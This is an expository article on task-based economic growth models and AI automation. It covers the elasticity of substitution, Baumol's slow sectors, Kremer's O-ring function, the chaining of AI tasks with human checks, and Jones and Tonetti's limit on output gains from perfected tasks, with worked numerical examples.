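# Growth models in which unautomated tasks limit output

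## How economists put automation into a growth model

Economists use task-based growth models to study how automation changes output, wages and the pace of growth. These models treat production as a set of tasks, some done by people and the rest by machines. Automation means that a machine takes over a task that people used to do. Interest in the models has grown with artificial intelligence (AI), which may let machines do many tasks that only people could do before. In some models, growth speeds up without limit once machines do enough of the work, while in others the few tasks left to people limit output, however good the machines become. Much of this difference depends on how far plenty of one task can make up for a shortage of another.

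### Tasks and production functions

*Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) introduces the task approach by listing the tasks needed to produce a shirt: design, fibre extraction, spinning, weaving or knitting, and dyeing, along with accounting, marketing, transport and sales. Either labour or capital can do each task, and capital includes software as well as machines. Early in the Industrial Revolution, machines took over much of the spinning and weaving from artisans. The automated share, β, is the fraction of all tasks that capital does. If the shirt took ten tasks of equal weight and machines did four, β would be 0.4.

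Nakamura and Zeira (2018), in *Automation and Unemployment*, credit Champernowne with the first model of this kind, in 1961. Joseph Zeira put tasks into a theory of growth in 1998, and economists still use models based on his. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use one to study how much of past US growth came from automation.

All of these models use a production function, a formula that gives the output produced from any combination of inputs. The simplest one for a whole economy is Y = F(K, L), where Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. Economists usually assume that doubling both inputs doubles output. In competitive markets, each unit of an input earns what one more unit would add to output, and under the doubling assumption these payments add up to total output. National income therefore splits into a capital share, which goes to the owners of machines,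 buildings and software, and a labour share, which goes to workers.

Growth in capital and labour rarely accounts for all the growth in output, and the remainder is growth in total factor productivity (TFP). Suppose output and capital both grow by 3% a year, labour grows by 1%, and the capital share is one third. Capital then contributes one percentage point of growth (a third of 3%) and labour contributes two thirds of a point, which leaves about 1.33 points for TFP.

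Acemoglu and Restrepo argue for modelling tasks mainly because the plain production function, F(K, L), allows only for technical change that makes capital or labour better at everything at once. A welding robot instead adds welding to the tasks capital can do, so it affects wages and income shares differently.

### The elasticity of substitution

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If the price of one task falls by 1% relative to another, buyers use σ% more of it relative to the other. Trammell and Korinek (2020) give everyday examples in *Economic growth under transformative AI*. Left and right shoes have a σ of zero, since a second left shoe is useless without a second right one. Food is a poor substitute for other goods, so people spent a larger share of their income on it when it was scarce. Factory goods easily replace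 handmade ones, and people spent a larger share of their income on factory goods once the Industrial Revolution made them plentiful.

The standard formula for combining tasks is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function:

Y = A · [ α₁X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂X₂^((σ−1)/σ) + … + αₙXₙ^((σ−1)/σ) ]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is output, n is the number of tasks, and Xᵢ is the amount of task i that people or machines perform. The weight αᵢ is how much task i matters, and the weights add up to one. A is the level of productivity, which multiplies everything else. When σ is below 1, the inner exponent, (σ−1)/σ, is negative, so a very abundant task adds almost nothing to the sum and the scarce tasks determine output. The outer exponent reverses the inner one, so that doubling the amount of every task doubles output. The formula is undefined at σ = 1, but as σ approaches 1 it approaches a simple product,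 Y = A · X₁^α₁ · X₂^α₂ · … · Xₙ^αₙ, which economists call the Cobb–Douglas function.

To illustrate the three cases, suppose there are two tasks of equal weight, one done by machines and one by people, and A = 1. Both tasks start at one unit, so output is also one. The machines' task then grows while the people's task stays at one unit.

| σ | Output when the machines' task grows 10-fold | Output when it grows 100-fold | Highest possible output | Machines' share of spending at 100-fold |
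|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit | 91% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit | 50% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 | 1% |

With σ at 0.5, the first tenfold improvement nearly doubles output and the second adds very little. The last column follows from relative prices. When a task becomes 100 times as plentiful, its relative price falls by a factor of 100^(1/σ). At σ = 0.5 the price falls by a factor of 10,000, so spending on the machines' task drops to a hundredth of spending on the people's task. At σ = 2 the price falls only tenfold, so spending on the machines' task rises to ten times spending on the people's task. At σ = 1 the fall in price cancels the rise in quantity, so the split of spending stays the same.

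Tasks are complements when σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1. Economists have to measure which case describes real work. Zeira's model is the borderline case, σ = 1.

### Zeira's model of automation

In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), Zeira tried to explain why some countries stay much richer than others. In the model, an innovation reduces the labour that production needs but raises the capital it needs. Only countries with high productivity adopt such innovations, and adoption widens their lead. As Nakamura and Zeira describe the mechanism, a producer buys a machine only if wages are high enough to make it cheaper than the workers it replaces. Once producers have automated some tasks, workers in the remaining ones have more capital to work with, so their productivity and wages rise, which makes the next machine worth buying.

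Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, boil this down to a version that brings out what it means for growth. One unit of labour produces one unit of any task that nobody has automated yet, and one unit of capital produces one unit of any automated task. Tasks combine with σ = 1. Add up the weights of all the automated tasks and call the total α. Leaving out an unimportant constant, output is then

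Y = A · K^α · L^(1−α).

If all tasks weigh the same, α is simply the automated share β.

Two results follow. The first is that the capital share equals α, so every newly automated task moves income from workers to the owners of capital. The second concerns long-run growth. Let g be the growth rate of A. Output per worker grows at g plus α times the growth rate of capital per worker. If the economy invests a constant fraction of its output, capital eventually grows as fast as output does. Writing G for that common growth rate per worker gives G = g + αG, and therefore

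G = g/(1 − α).

The division by 1 − α comes from reinvestment. A productivity gain raises output, part of the extra output becomes new capital, and the new capital raises output again, by a fraction α of the first gain. Later rounds add α², α³ and so on, so the total gain is 1/(1 − α) times the first.

With TFP growth of 1.33%, as in the earlier example, output per worker grows by 2% a year when α is one third, 2.7% when it is one half, 4% when it is two thirds, and about 13% when it is nine tenths. Nothing in this model slows growth as people run out of tasks, and each further step of automation adds more to growth than the one before.

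### Stable growth, balanced growth and explosive growth

Automation has continued for two centuries, through steam, electricity and computers, but the growth rate has not risen with it. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, puts US growth at roughly 2% a year for 150 years. In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor listed basic facts that any theory of growth should reproduce, including steady productivity growth and steady shares of income going to wages and profits. The labour share has averaged about two thirds.

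A growth path is balanced when output and capital grow at constant rates and the income shares stay constant. Such a path is hard to get from a model. If σ between capital and labour is below 1, neither accumulating capital nor improving it can keep raising output per person indefinitely. Trammell and Korinek cite Uzawa's 1961 result that sustained growth then requires labour-augmenting technical change, which acts as if each worker had become several.

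Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019), in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts*, point out that Kaldor presented no data to support his facts. They checked the facts against American and British figures since the Second World War and found that constant trends still describe most of the data reasonably well. But growth in output per worker has slowed in both countries since the 1970s, and the US labour share has fallen since 1990.

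That fall has continued. Fortune (2026) reported a labour share of 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the official series began in 1947. (The series covers a different part of the economy from the one Herrendorf and colleagues used, so its level is not comparable with two thirds.) A year later the share was another 1.6% lower, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm Business Sector* (2026) series. Zeira's model predicts a falling labour share, but it also ties a rising capital share to faster growth, which has not appeared. US labour productivity has risen by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, the same as its average since 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics 2026). Between 2007 and 2019 it rose by only 1.5% a year. So the recent data support at most half of the prediction. Nakamura and Zeira concede that the original 1998 version has two further faults. It leaves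 no room for TFP growth, and its labour share eventually falls to zero.

Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a later version of their survey, note that steady growth looks like a recent anomaly over a longer horizon, because world growth clearly accelerated with the Industrial Revolution. Growth is explosive when its rate keeps rising, and Aghion and colleagues distinguish two types of explosion. In a Type I explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but is finite at every date. This happens in their model if machines do every task, so that Y = A · K, and A keeps improving. For example, if the economy invests a fifth of its output and a unit of capital yields 0.3 units of output a year, capital grows by 6% a year, ignoring wear and tear. Once A has doubled, capital grows by 12% a year.

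In a Type II explosion, output becomes infinite at a finite date. If output takes 35 years to double, and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, it doubles infinitely many times within 70 years. Trammell and Korinek note that physics rules this out. Output could still follow a path that resembles an explosion for a while, until land, energy or something else runs short.

### Baumol's argument about slow sectors

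Setting σ at 1 fixes each task's share of spending, however cheap the task becomes. William Baumol had already described an economy without that restriction in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* (1967). He divides the economy into a sector where output per hour keeps rising, such as manufacturing, and one where it can barely rise, such as live music. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labour, which can't sensibly be reduced. Wages rise in both sectors because workers can move between them. If wages and manufacturing productivity both rise by 2% a year, a manufactured good costs no more to make than before, while a concert costs 2% more every year and about twice as much after 35 years. If buyers readily give up concerts, fewer are performed. If they keep buying both in the same proportions, manufactures shrink as a share of spending, the slow sector employs more and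 more of the workforce, and growth falls toward zero. In that second case, if workers are evenly split between the sectors to begin with, total output grows by 1% a year at first, but after fifty years the slow sector employs 73% of workers and growth is down to about 0.5%.

Baumol took the gap in productivity growth as given and counted only labour costs, so his model has no capital share. In the later model by Aghion and colleagues, automation causes the gap. When σ is below 1, automated tasks become cheap and their share of spending falls, so the capital share can stay well under 100% even when machines do nearly everything.

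## Weak links inside a job or a firm

In Baumol's economy, slow tasks hold back growth by absorbing a growing share of the workforce. Inside a single firm, a badly done task can limit output more directly, by ruining the work done on all the others. The space shuttle Challenger had thousands of components, and it exploded in 1986 because one kind, the rubber seals called O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold.

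### Kremer's O-ring production function

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named a production function after the accident. A product takes n tasks, and q is the share of the product's value that survives, on average, when a worker performs one of them. A q of 0.95 can mean that the worker does the task perfectly 95% of the time and ruins the product the other 5%. Kremer assumes that mistakes in different tasks are independent, so the shares multiply. Leaving out capital, expected output is

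Y = q₁ · q₂ · … · qₙ · nB,

where B is output per worker when nobody makes a mistake.

If a product depends on ten tasks that each succeed 95% of the time, it comes out right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). Perfecting nine of the tasks raises this to 95%, and only improving the tenth can raise it further. Improving the tenth task also becomes more valuable. One extra percentage point of reliability there now adds a full point to the product's success rate, whereas before it added only 0.63 points, because something went wrong in the other nine tasks 37% of the time. The economist David Autor applied this reasoning to automation in 2015. In a passage quoted in *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), he argued that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable.

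The effects of failures also multiply. If skill halves in two tasks, say machine maintenance and accounting, output falls by 75%, and so does the reward for skill in any other task. A firm can't make up for poor quality with quantity, for example by replacing one good chef with two mediocre ones.

The same multiplication leads firms to match good workers with good workers. Suppose two firms each need two tasks done, and of the four available workers, two have a q of 0.9 and two have a q of 0.6. If each firm hires one of each, both products succeed 54% of the time, for an average of 1.08 good products. If one firm hires both of the better workers, the success rates are 81% and 36%, for an average of 1.17. Competition leads to the second arrangement because a firm that already has one good worker gains 27 percentage points from hiring another good worker instead of a weak one, while a firm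 with a weak worker gains only 18 and is outbid.

Small differences in skill then produce large differences in output and pay. With ten tasks, a team at 95% produces 72% more than a team at 90%. Kremer thought this might help explain why wages differ so much between rich and poor countries, and why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks. He conceded that each of these facts may have other causes, so they are fairly weak evidence for the function.

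Pairing strong workers with weaker ones is also better when one worker backs up the other, as in a cockpit where a flight fails only if both pilots fail. If two pilots each succeed with probability 0.9 and two with probability 0.6, putting one of each in both cockpits gives an average of 1.92 safe flights out of two, compared with 1.83 if the two best pilots fly together.

### Automating part of a job

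Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, apply Kremer's idea to a single job. The job consists of several essential tasks whose qualities multiply, and the worker has a fixed number of hours to divide among them. For any task, the firm can rent a machine that does it at a given quality. If it does, the worker spends the same hours on fewer tasks and does each better, which Gans and Goldfarb call the focus mechanism. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent* (2026), gives the example of a lawyer who no longer has to review documents and can take more care over strategy.

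*How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, an essay in the economist Alex Imas's newsletter, sets out the model in more detail. The quality of a task rises in proportion to the hours the worker spends on it. Let q be the quality of each task when the worker spreads the day over all n of them, and m the quality of a machine. Automating k tasks then changes output from qⁿ to

mᵏ · (q · n/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

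To illustrate, take a job with four tasks and an eight-hour day. The worker starts with a quality of 1 in each task, and the machines also have a quality of 1. (Quality is an index here and can go above 1, unlike Kremer's q.)

| Tasks automated | Hours for each remaining task | Quality of each remaining task | Output | Machine quality needed to keep output at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 | – |
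| 1 | 2.7 | 1.33 | 2.37 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0.63 |
| 4 | – | – | 1 | 1 |

A machine can be much worse at a task than the worker and still raise output, because it frees the worker's time for other tasks. The worker's income can also rise, since good work on those other tasks now adds more to output.

Automating one task also changes the return to automating the next. Suppose a machine costs 1.45 units of output to rent. One machine adds 1.37 units, which doesn't cover its rent, but two machines together add 3 units and cost 2.90. A firm that assessed the tasks one at a time would rent neither. This is why Gans and Goldfarb expect firms to adopt machines in bundles, even if the machines improve smoothly. They also conclude that when tasks are complements, the usual indices of exposure to AI, which add up the tasks in a job that AI could do, overstate how many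 workers AI will displace.

The gains in the table are so large because doubling the time on a task doubles its quality. If doubling the time raised quality by only 10%, automating the first task would raise output by 13% instead of 137%, and the machine would have to be 89% as good as the worker to avoid lowering output. The gains therefore depend heavily on how much extra time improves people's work. The data that Gans says researchers should collect include workers' use of time before and after adoption and the quality of the work left to them.

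If a machine takes over the last task too, output in the example falls from 4 to 1, because a worker with the whole day for one task reaches a quality of 4 and the machine only 1. But the firm saves the wage, so it will replace the worker if the wage exceeds the lost output plus the rent of the last machine. Imas's essay stresses this saving. A $10 million system saves the whole wage if it takes over the only task left, but if it takes over one of 20 tasks, the firm still has to pay the worker. By this reasoning, truck drivers, whose job is mostly driving, are at greater risk than management consultants, even though AI can already help with more of a consultant's tasks.

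A worker's pay could rise as each task is automated, then fall to zero when the last one is automated. It might also stop rising before that point. Gans notes that the effect on wages becomes hard to predict once full automation is credible, because the firm has a better alternative to the worker.

When output per worker rises, the number of workers the firm keeps also depends on demand. In the essay's example, ten workers who each make one calculator a day become able to make ten each. If customers still want only ten calculators a day, nine of the workers lose their jobs. If lower prices attract enough new buyers, the firm hires more workers.

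### Handing over a run of tasks

In Gans and Goldfarb's model, machines need no supervision and the order of the tasks doesn't matter. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) builds its model around checking AI's work and the order of tasks. A firm must complete a sequence of tasks. A person can do each task by hand, or prompt an AI system and check the result, repeating until it is right. The person can also hand over several adjacent tasks at once, called a chain, and check only the last result. A data scientist might have AI fetch the data, analyse it and draft a report, then read only the report.

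If the final check takes t minutes and the AI succeeds at three tasks with probabilities q₁, q₂ and q₃, the chain takes t/(q₁q₂q₃) minutes on average. The probabilities multiply as they do in Kremer's function, but a failure costs only another attempt. Demirer and colleagues give an example with three tasks, here in minutes:

| Task | By hand | One AI attempt, with prompting and checking | AI success rate | Average time with AI, task by task |
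|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If each task is assigned separately, the person should do the first two and the AI the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. If the AI does all three in a chain, it succeeds only about 26% of the time, but each attempt takes just the four minutes at the end, so the total is 15.6 minutes. The chain is faster overall, so the AI does the second task even though a person does it in about half the time.

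This result assumes that the final check catches every error and takes no longer for a long chain than for a short one. Demirer and colleagues point out that a little extra checking time for each added task would not change the logic. But if checking a three-task chain took more than about nine minutes, the chain would be slower than the task-by-task arrangement.

The order of tasks also matters. In another example, a workflow has two tasks that suit AI fairly well and two that do not. If the two kinds alternate, AI isn't worth using, and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two suitable tasks come one after the other, one check covers both, and the total falls to about 24 minutes.

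Better AI then brings uneven gains. If a job has only the second and third tasks from the table, the fastest option is to use no AI while its quality is below 0.5, and the work takes 14 minutes. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does the easier task, and the total falls slowly to about 10.3 minutes. Above that, the firm chains the two tasks, and the total drops to 4 minutes at a quality of 1, where AI never fails. An extra hundredth of quality saves about three seconds just before the switch to chaining and more than a minute just after it. Demirer and colleagues compare this with steam power and electricity, which brought modest gains until firms had reorganised production around them.

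They also looked for signs of chaining in data on how people use AI. They took the tasks of US occupations from O\*NET, a government-sponsored database, and used records of conversations with Anthropic's Claude to identify the tasks people already give to AI, about 13% of the total. O\*NET doesn't list tasks in order, so they used a language model to arrange them. Unbroken runs of AI tasks averaged 1.45 tasks, longer than in 1,000 random reorderings. In a second dataset, of 525 groups of business processes whose order practitioners had recorded, runs averaged only 1.16 tasks, still longer than chance would produce.

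Demirer and colleagues also compared similar tasks in different occupations and found that a task was 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to be done by AI if an adjacent task was, after controlling for differences between groups of occupations or types of work. Whether AI did a task two places away made no clear difference. In the business processes, AI did fewer of the tasks in workflows where the tasks suited to it were more dispersed, but dispersion had no detectable effect in the occupations.

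Demirer and colleagues say that all of these are associations. AI may suit neighbouring tasks simply because the tasks resemble each other. The conversation records show which kinds of task people bring to Claude, but not whether they skipped the checks in between, and the savings in the model come from skipping those checks.

### From firms to the whole economy

Models of whole economies usually combine tasks with a CES function instead, and output has a limit for a different reason. Kremer multiplies the qualities of tasks, much as the Cobb–Douglas function (σ = 1) multiplies quantities. In his model, perfecting nine tasks out of ten raises output by a limited amount because no success rate can exceed 100%. In a CES function with σ below 1, total output has a limit even if the output of the automated tasks grows forever. In an example from *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*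 (Autor 2026), infinitely productive software raises GDP by only about 2%.

The CES function also leaves out the order of tasks, and in it small improvements bring small gains. Inside a firm, bundling and chaining can make gains come in jumps, and *Workflows and Automation* (Trammell, 2026) gives another reason they might. People often get better at one task by doing related ones. If workers keep doing some tasks that could be automated in order to stay good at the rest, automating the first few tasks in a related group adds little or nothing to output, and automating the remaining ones adds more.

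The two kinds of model can still be compatible. Demirer and colleagues show that an economy of firms that each use inputs in fixed proportions can, under further assumptions, behave like a CES function with σ below 1. Each firm keeps the same mix of inputs, but when the labour that checks AI output becomes relatively cheaper, AI becomes worthwhile for more firms, which changes the economy's overall mix. Their derivation works for any σ between 0 and 1, so it doesn't help in choosing a value. Economists also can't infer from national data how tasks fit together inside firms. Weak links can also exist between firms that supply one another, as in Jones's *Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* (2008).

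Labour also adjusts differently at the two levels. In Gans and Goldfarb's model, a worker whose job is partly automated gives more attention to the rest of that job. In *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation might affect a whole economy, workers leave automated tasks for any tasks that still need people. The more easily workers move, the more of these remaining tasks the economy can perform, and the less those tasks limit output. In Kremer's model of a firm, extra workers would not fix a weak link unless they were more skilled.

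## The limit on output when only some tasks are perfected

Jones and Tonetti give a formula for how much output would rise if machines became infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else in the economy changed. The formula assumes that the people who used to do those tasks don't move to other work. If they did, output would rise by much more.

### The formula for infinite productivity

Let X₁ be the amount of the tasks that machines will perfect and X₂ the amount of all other tasks. With these two groups, and with the productivity level A set to one, the CES function can take this form:

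Y^((σ−1)/σ) = α₁X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂X₂^((σ−1)/σ)

In competitive markets, each term on the right divided by the total equals that group's cost share. If the tasks that machines will perfect have cost share s, the X₁ term is a fraction s of the total and the X₂ term is a fraction 1 − s.

Now let X₁ grow without limit. When σ is below 1 the exponent is negative, so the X₁ term shrinks to zero, while the X₂ term stays as it was. The total therefore falls to 1 − s of its former value. If Y′ is the new level of output,

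(Y′/Y)^((σ−1)/σ) = 1 − s.

Raising both sides to the power σ/(σ−1) gives Jones and Tonetti's result:

Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

In the earlier example with two tasks of equal weight and σ at 0.5, the machines' task starts with half of all spending, so the formula puts the limit at twice the initial output, which matches the table there. Once that task has grown 100-fold, its cost share is only 1%, and perfecting it from then on adds another 1% to total output.

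When the cost share s is small, the gain is roughly s times σ/(1 − σ), which is s at σ = 0.5 and 3s at σ = 0.75. In the slides for *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones uses the simpler rule that infinite amounts of a task raise GDP by the task's share of GDP. This is a good approximation only when the share is small and σ is close to 0.5.

### Why the number of tasks doesn't matter

Jones also states in his slides that making 17 of 20 links infinitely strong can have modest effects. The size of the effect depends on the 17 links' share of the economy's spending. At σ = 0.3, perfecting them raises output by 10% if they account for 20% of spending and by 125% if they account for 85%.

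The cost share works better than a count of tasks because it reflects both how much a task matters and how scarce it currently is. An important task can have a small cost share if machines already do it cheaply, so improving it further adds little. For example, Jones and Tonetti report that a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet only about 3% of private business income goes to computers. By the formula, infinitely good computers would add 1.3% to output at σ = 0.3 if they took over no new tasks.

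A count of tasks also depends on how finely someone divides the work. Writing a report could be one task or five, but spending on it is the same either way. Jones and Tonetti give a more practical reason for using spending, which is that it appears in the national accounts, while the fraction of tasks that machines have perfected is hard to observe.

### Software, cognitive work and existing machines

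Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which they put at about 2% of GDP, and to cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker with a computer could do. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, which gives a cost share of one third. The formula also works for the tasks that machines already do, using the capital share, which they put at 42% for the US private business sector in 2023.

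| Tasks that machines perfect | Cost share | Gain in output at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive labour | 33% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Everything machines already do | 42% | 26% | 72% | 413% |

(For cognitive labour at σ = 0.3, their baseline value, Jones and Tonetti print 18%, but the formula gives 19%.)

The software figure is small partly because it covers only the tasks that software does now. Much better software would presumably take over work that people do, and the gain from that belongs in the row for cognitive labour.

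The cost share of cognitive work is uncertain. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, count 62% of US workers in cognitive occupations. If labour receives 60% of income and everyone earns the same wage, these workers' wages are about 37% of GDP, and the gain in output at σ = 0.3 is 22%. But their definition includes nurses and teachers, who do plenty of work that no remote worker could do.

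A later version of Jones's essay seems to use a larger share and a lower σ. In that version, cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs and the gain is again 19%, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a blog post by the managing editor of the journal that published the essay. With a share of one half, the formula gives 19% if σ is 0.2, the value that Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports from Jones and Tonetti's paper. If σ were 0.3, the gain would be 35%. The two estimates of 19% therefore agree only because the larger share and lower σ happen to offset each other.

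At low values of σ, assuming infinite productivity hardly affects the answer. At σ = 0.3, doubling the output of cognitive tasks would raise total output by 14%, and a tenfold increase would raise it by almost the full 19% that infinite productivity would give.

### What happens when displaced workers move

Jones and Tonetti derive the formula "assuming no other changes", which keeps X₂ fixed. That makes sense for the machines already in use, because if they became infinitely productive, the spare ones could not do the tasks that still need people. It makes less sense for cognitive labour, because if machines did all of it, half the workforce would be free to do other work.

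To see how much this matters, divide the economy into three groups of tasks: cognitive labour, other labour, and tasks that machines already do. Each has a third of spending, and the amount of each starts at one. At σ = 0.3 the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −7/3, so output is

Y = [⅓C^(−7/3) + ⅓N^(−7/3) + ⅓M^(−7/3)]^(−3/7),

where C, N and M are the amounts of cognitive, other human and machine tasks. Perfecting cognitive work removes the C term.

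If nobody moves, N and M stay at one. The sum in the brackets is then 0.667, and output rises to 1.19.

Suppose instead that the displaced workers all move to the remaining human tasks and do them as well as the people already there. The two groups of workers started with equal shares of income, so if their pay was equal, the groups were the same size, and N doubles. Since 2^(−7/3) is 0.198, the sum is ⅓ × 0.198 + ⅓ × 1, or 0.399. Output rises 48%, to 1.48. It doesn't rise further because the stock of machines hasn't changed, and the machines' tasks are now the scarce ones.

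The gain is larger still if the economy has only one kind of input, which can do any task. Perfecting a third of the economy then releases a third of this input. When it spreads over the remaining tasks, each of them gets 1.5 times as much as before, so output is 1.5 × 1.19 = 1.78, a gain of 78%. In general, moving a single input multiplies the original result by 1/(1 − s), so the formula becomes

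Y′/Y = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)).

Over a longer period, firms can also build more machines. If they keep doing so until machines cost no more to rent than before, capital and output both rise to 2.7 times their initial levels. As a check, setting N to 2 and M to 2.7 makes the sum in the brackets about 0.099, which gives an output of 2.7.

| What happens after machines perfect cognitive work | Output at σ = 0.3 | At σ = 0.5 | At σ = 0.75 |
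|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Displaced workers move, capital stays fixed | 1.48 | 2 | 4.7 |
| A single input moves to all remaining tasks | 1.78 | 2.25 | 5.1 |
| Displaced workers move and capital expands | 2.7 | 4 | 16 |

At σ = 0.3, the assumption about inputs matters about as much as raising σ from 0.3 to 0.7 would. It matters less in absolute terms for software. Perfect software adds only 2.9% to output with a single movable input, compared with 0.9% without one.

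Wages depend even more on whether capital can expand. When displaced workers move and capital stays fixed, the labour share falls from two thirds to 17%, and the average wage falls by 63% even though output is 48% higher. Machines become so expensive relative to people that firms would probably give some machine tasks back to workers, but Jones and Tonetti's model doesn't allow this. If it did, wages would fall less and output would rise further. If capital expands fully, wages rise 2.7-fold along with output.

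Korinek and colleagues assume that the capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in the price of renting it. On that assumption, output in the example reaches about 2.6 times its initial level, close to the full effect. They concede that this requires more capital than five years of saving at historical rates would provide. They justify it by noting that companies can build computing capacity in a year or two. But the example also needs the rest of the capital stock, such as factories and vehicles, to more than double, which would surely take longer.

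Workers may not move quickly either. Korinek and colleagues point out that a software engineer may find it hard to become an electrician. In normal times, about one in seven people who find a job are switching between cognitive and other occupations. In the most extreme of their three scenarios for 2030, AI displaces cognitive workers faster than other employers hire them, and nearly one in five is unemployed.

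GDP in that scenario is still 32% higher than it would be without AI. By then AI does work that used to account for 18% of GDP, at a bit less than half the former cost. With σ at 0.5, as in their model, the fixed-input formula would limit the gain to 22% even if AI were infinitely productive at that work. The gain in the scenario exceeds this limit mainly because workers and capital adjust. The scenario illustrates what the model implies, and Korinek and colleagues attach no probability to it.

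### Making the remaining tasks more productive

Moving workers is only one way to increase X₂. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, suggests several others that Jones and Tonetti's model leaves out. Companies have a strong incentive to aim their research at whichever tasks limit output. AI systems could act as additional workers, whose numbers grow with investment. And machines could help people with the remaining tasks without replacing them.

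All of these would raise the limit in proportion. Once machines have perfected their tasks, only the X₂ term is left, so a 10% increase in the amount of every remaining task raises output by 10%. Before that, when the remaining tasks accounted for two thirds of spending, the same improvement would have added only about 6%. As in Kremer's model of a firm, perfecting some tasks makes it more valuable to improve the others. Coey offers these ideas as possible extensions and does not model how much they would raise the limit.

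Bayesian Investor argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. The post predicts that general-purpose robots will be able to do most economically necessary work by around 2030, after which the main limits will be inputs such as energy. If companies can build more of whatever is scarce, σ matters much less, because shortages don't last. But Conversable Economist notes that AI will not create more land or natural resources. For any input that nobody can produce more of, σ still determines how much the shortage reduces output.

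### Amdahl's law

Computer scientists know a similar limit as Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, a computer designer who argued in 1967 that adding processors speeds up only part of a program. If one step takes a share s of the running time and becomes k times faster, the whole program becomes

1/((1 − s) + s/k)

times faster. For a step that takes a third of the time, a tenfold speed-up makes the program 1.43 times faster, and an infinite speed-up makes it 1.5 times faster.

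The fixed-input CES function gives the same numbers as Amdahl's law at σ = 0.5, but this is a coincidence. A program's σ is zero, because it has to run all of its steps and extra runs of one step can't replace another. In an economy with a σ of zero and fixed inputs, perfecting some of the tasks would add nothing to output. A program gains because the processor uses the time it saves for the other steps. Amdahl's law is therefore the formula for a single movable input, (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ)), with σ set to zero.

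Amdahl's law therefore gives a useful lower bound on the gain in output. If an economy could move all its inputs freely, perfecting a third of it would raise output by at least 50%, however poorly its tasks substitute for one another. The 19% gain in Jones and Tonetti's example is below that bound because the displaced workers stay idle. Moving those workers to other tasks raises the gain to 48%, which is still slightly below the bound because they can't do the machines' tasks and the stock of machines stays fixed.

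### What happens as σ approaches 1

As σ rises towards 1, the exponent σ/(1 − σ) grows without limit, and so does the largest possible gain. The next table shows this for cognitive labour, with its cost share set at one third and other inputs held fixed.

| σ | Output when cognitive tasks grow 10-fold | Output when they grow 1,000-fold | Highest possible output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
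| 0.5 | 1.43 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.75 | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 38 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 10 | no limit |

At σ = 0.95 the limit is more than 2,000 times initial output, and the economy would run into some other constraint long before reaching it. For a tenfold improvement, it makes little difference whether σ is 0.9 or exactly 1. For very small improvements σ makes no difference, because the gain is the improvement multiplied by the improved tasks' share of costs (Hulten's theorem).

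The absence of a limit also doesn't guarantee a large gain. At σ = 1, output is proportional to the amount of the improved tasks raised to the power s, their cost share. Software's cost share is 2%, so making it 1,000 times as productive would raise output by only 15%.

These calculations assume that σ stays the same however plentiful the perfected tasks become. Economists can estimate σ only from past changes, and the same value might not hold after a 1,000-fold increase. This is a smaller problem when σ is low, because most of the gain then comes from the first doubling.

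### A one-time gain and lasting growth

The formula gives a change in the level of output and does not determine the growth rate afterwards. A gain of 19% is worth about nine years of growth at 2% a year. If it arrived evenly over a decade, it would add about 1.75 percentage points to annual growth in that decade and nothing after it. The gain from perfect software at σ = 0.3 is worth about five months of growth at 2% a year.

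Growth could even be slower after machines perfect some tasks than it was before. Suppose the output of cognitive tasks has been growing by 4% a year and the output of all other tasks by 1%. If a third of spending goes to cognitive tasks, total output grows by 2%. Once machines perfect the cognitive tasks, improving them further is worthless, all spending goes to the other tasks, and growth falls to 1%.

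For growth to stay higher, machines have to keep perfecting additional tasks. If every year they perfected tasks that accounted for 2% of that year's spending, output would rise by an extra 0.9% a year at σ = 0.3 with fixed inputs, or by 2.9% a year with a single movable input. The tasks perfected each year would be a smaller part of the original list, because the remaining tasks would always account for all spending.

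## How strongly tasks complement one another

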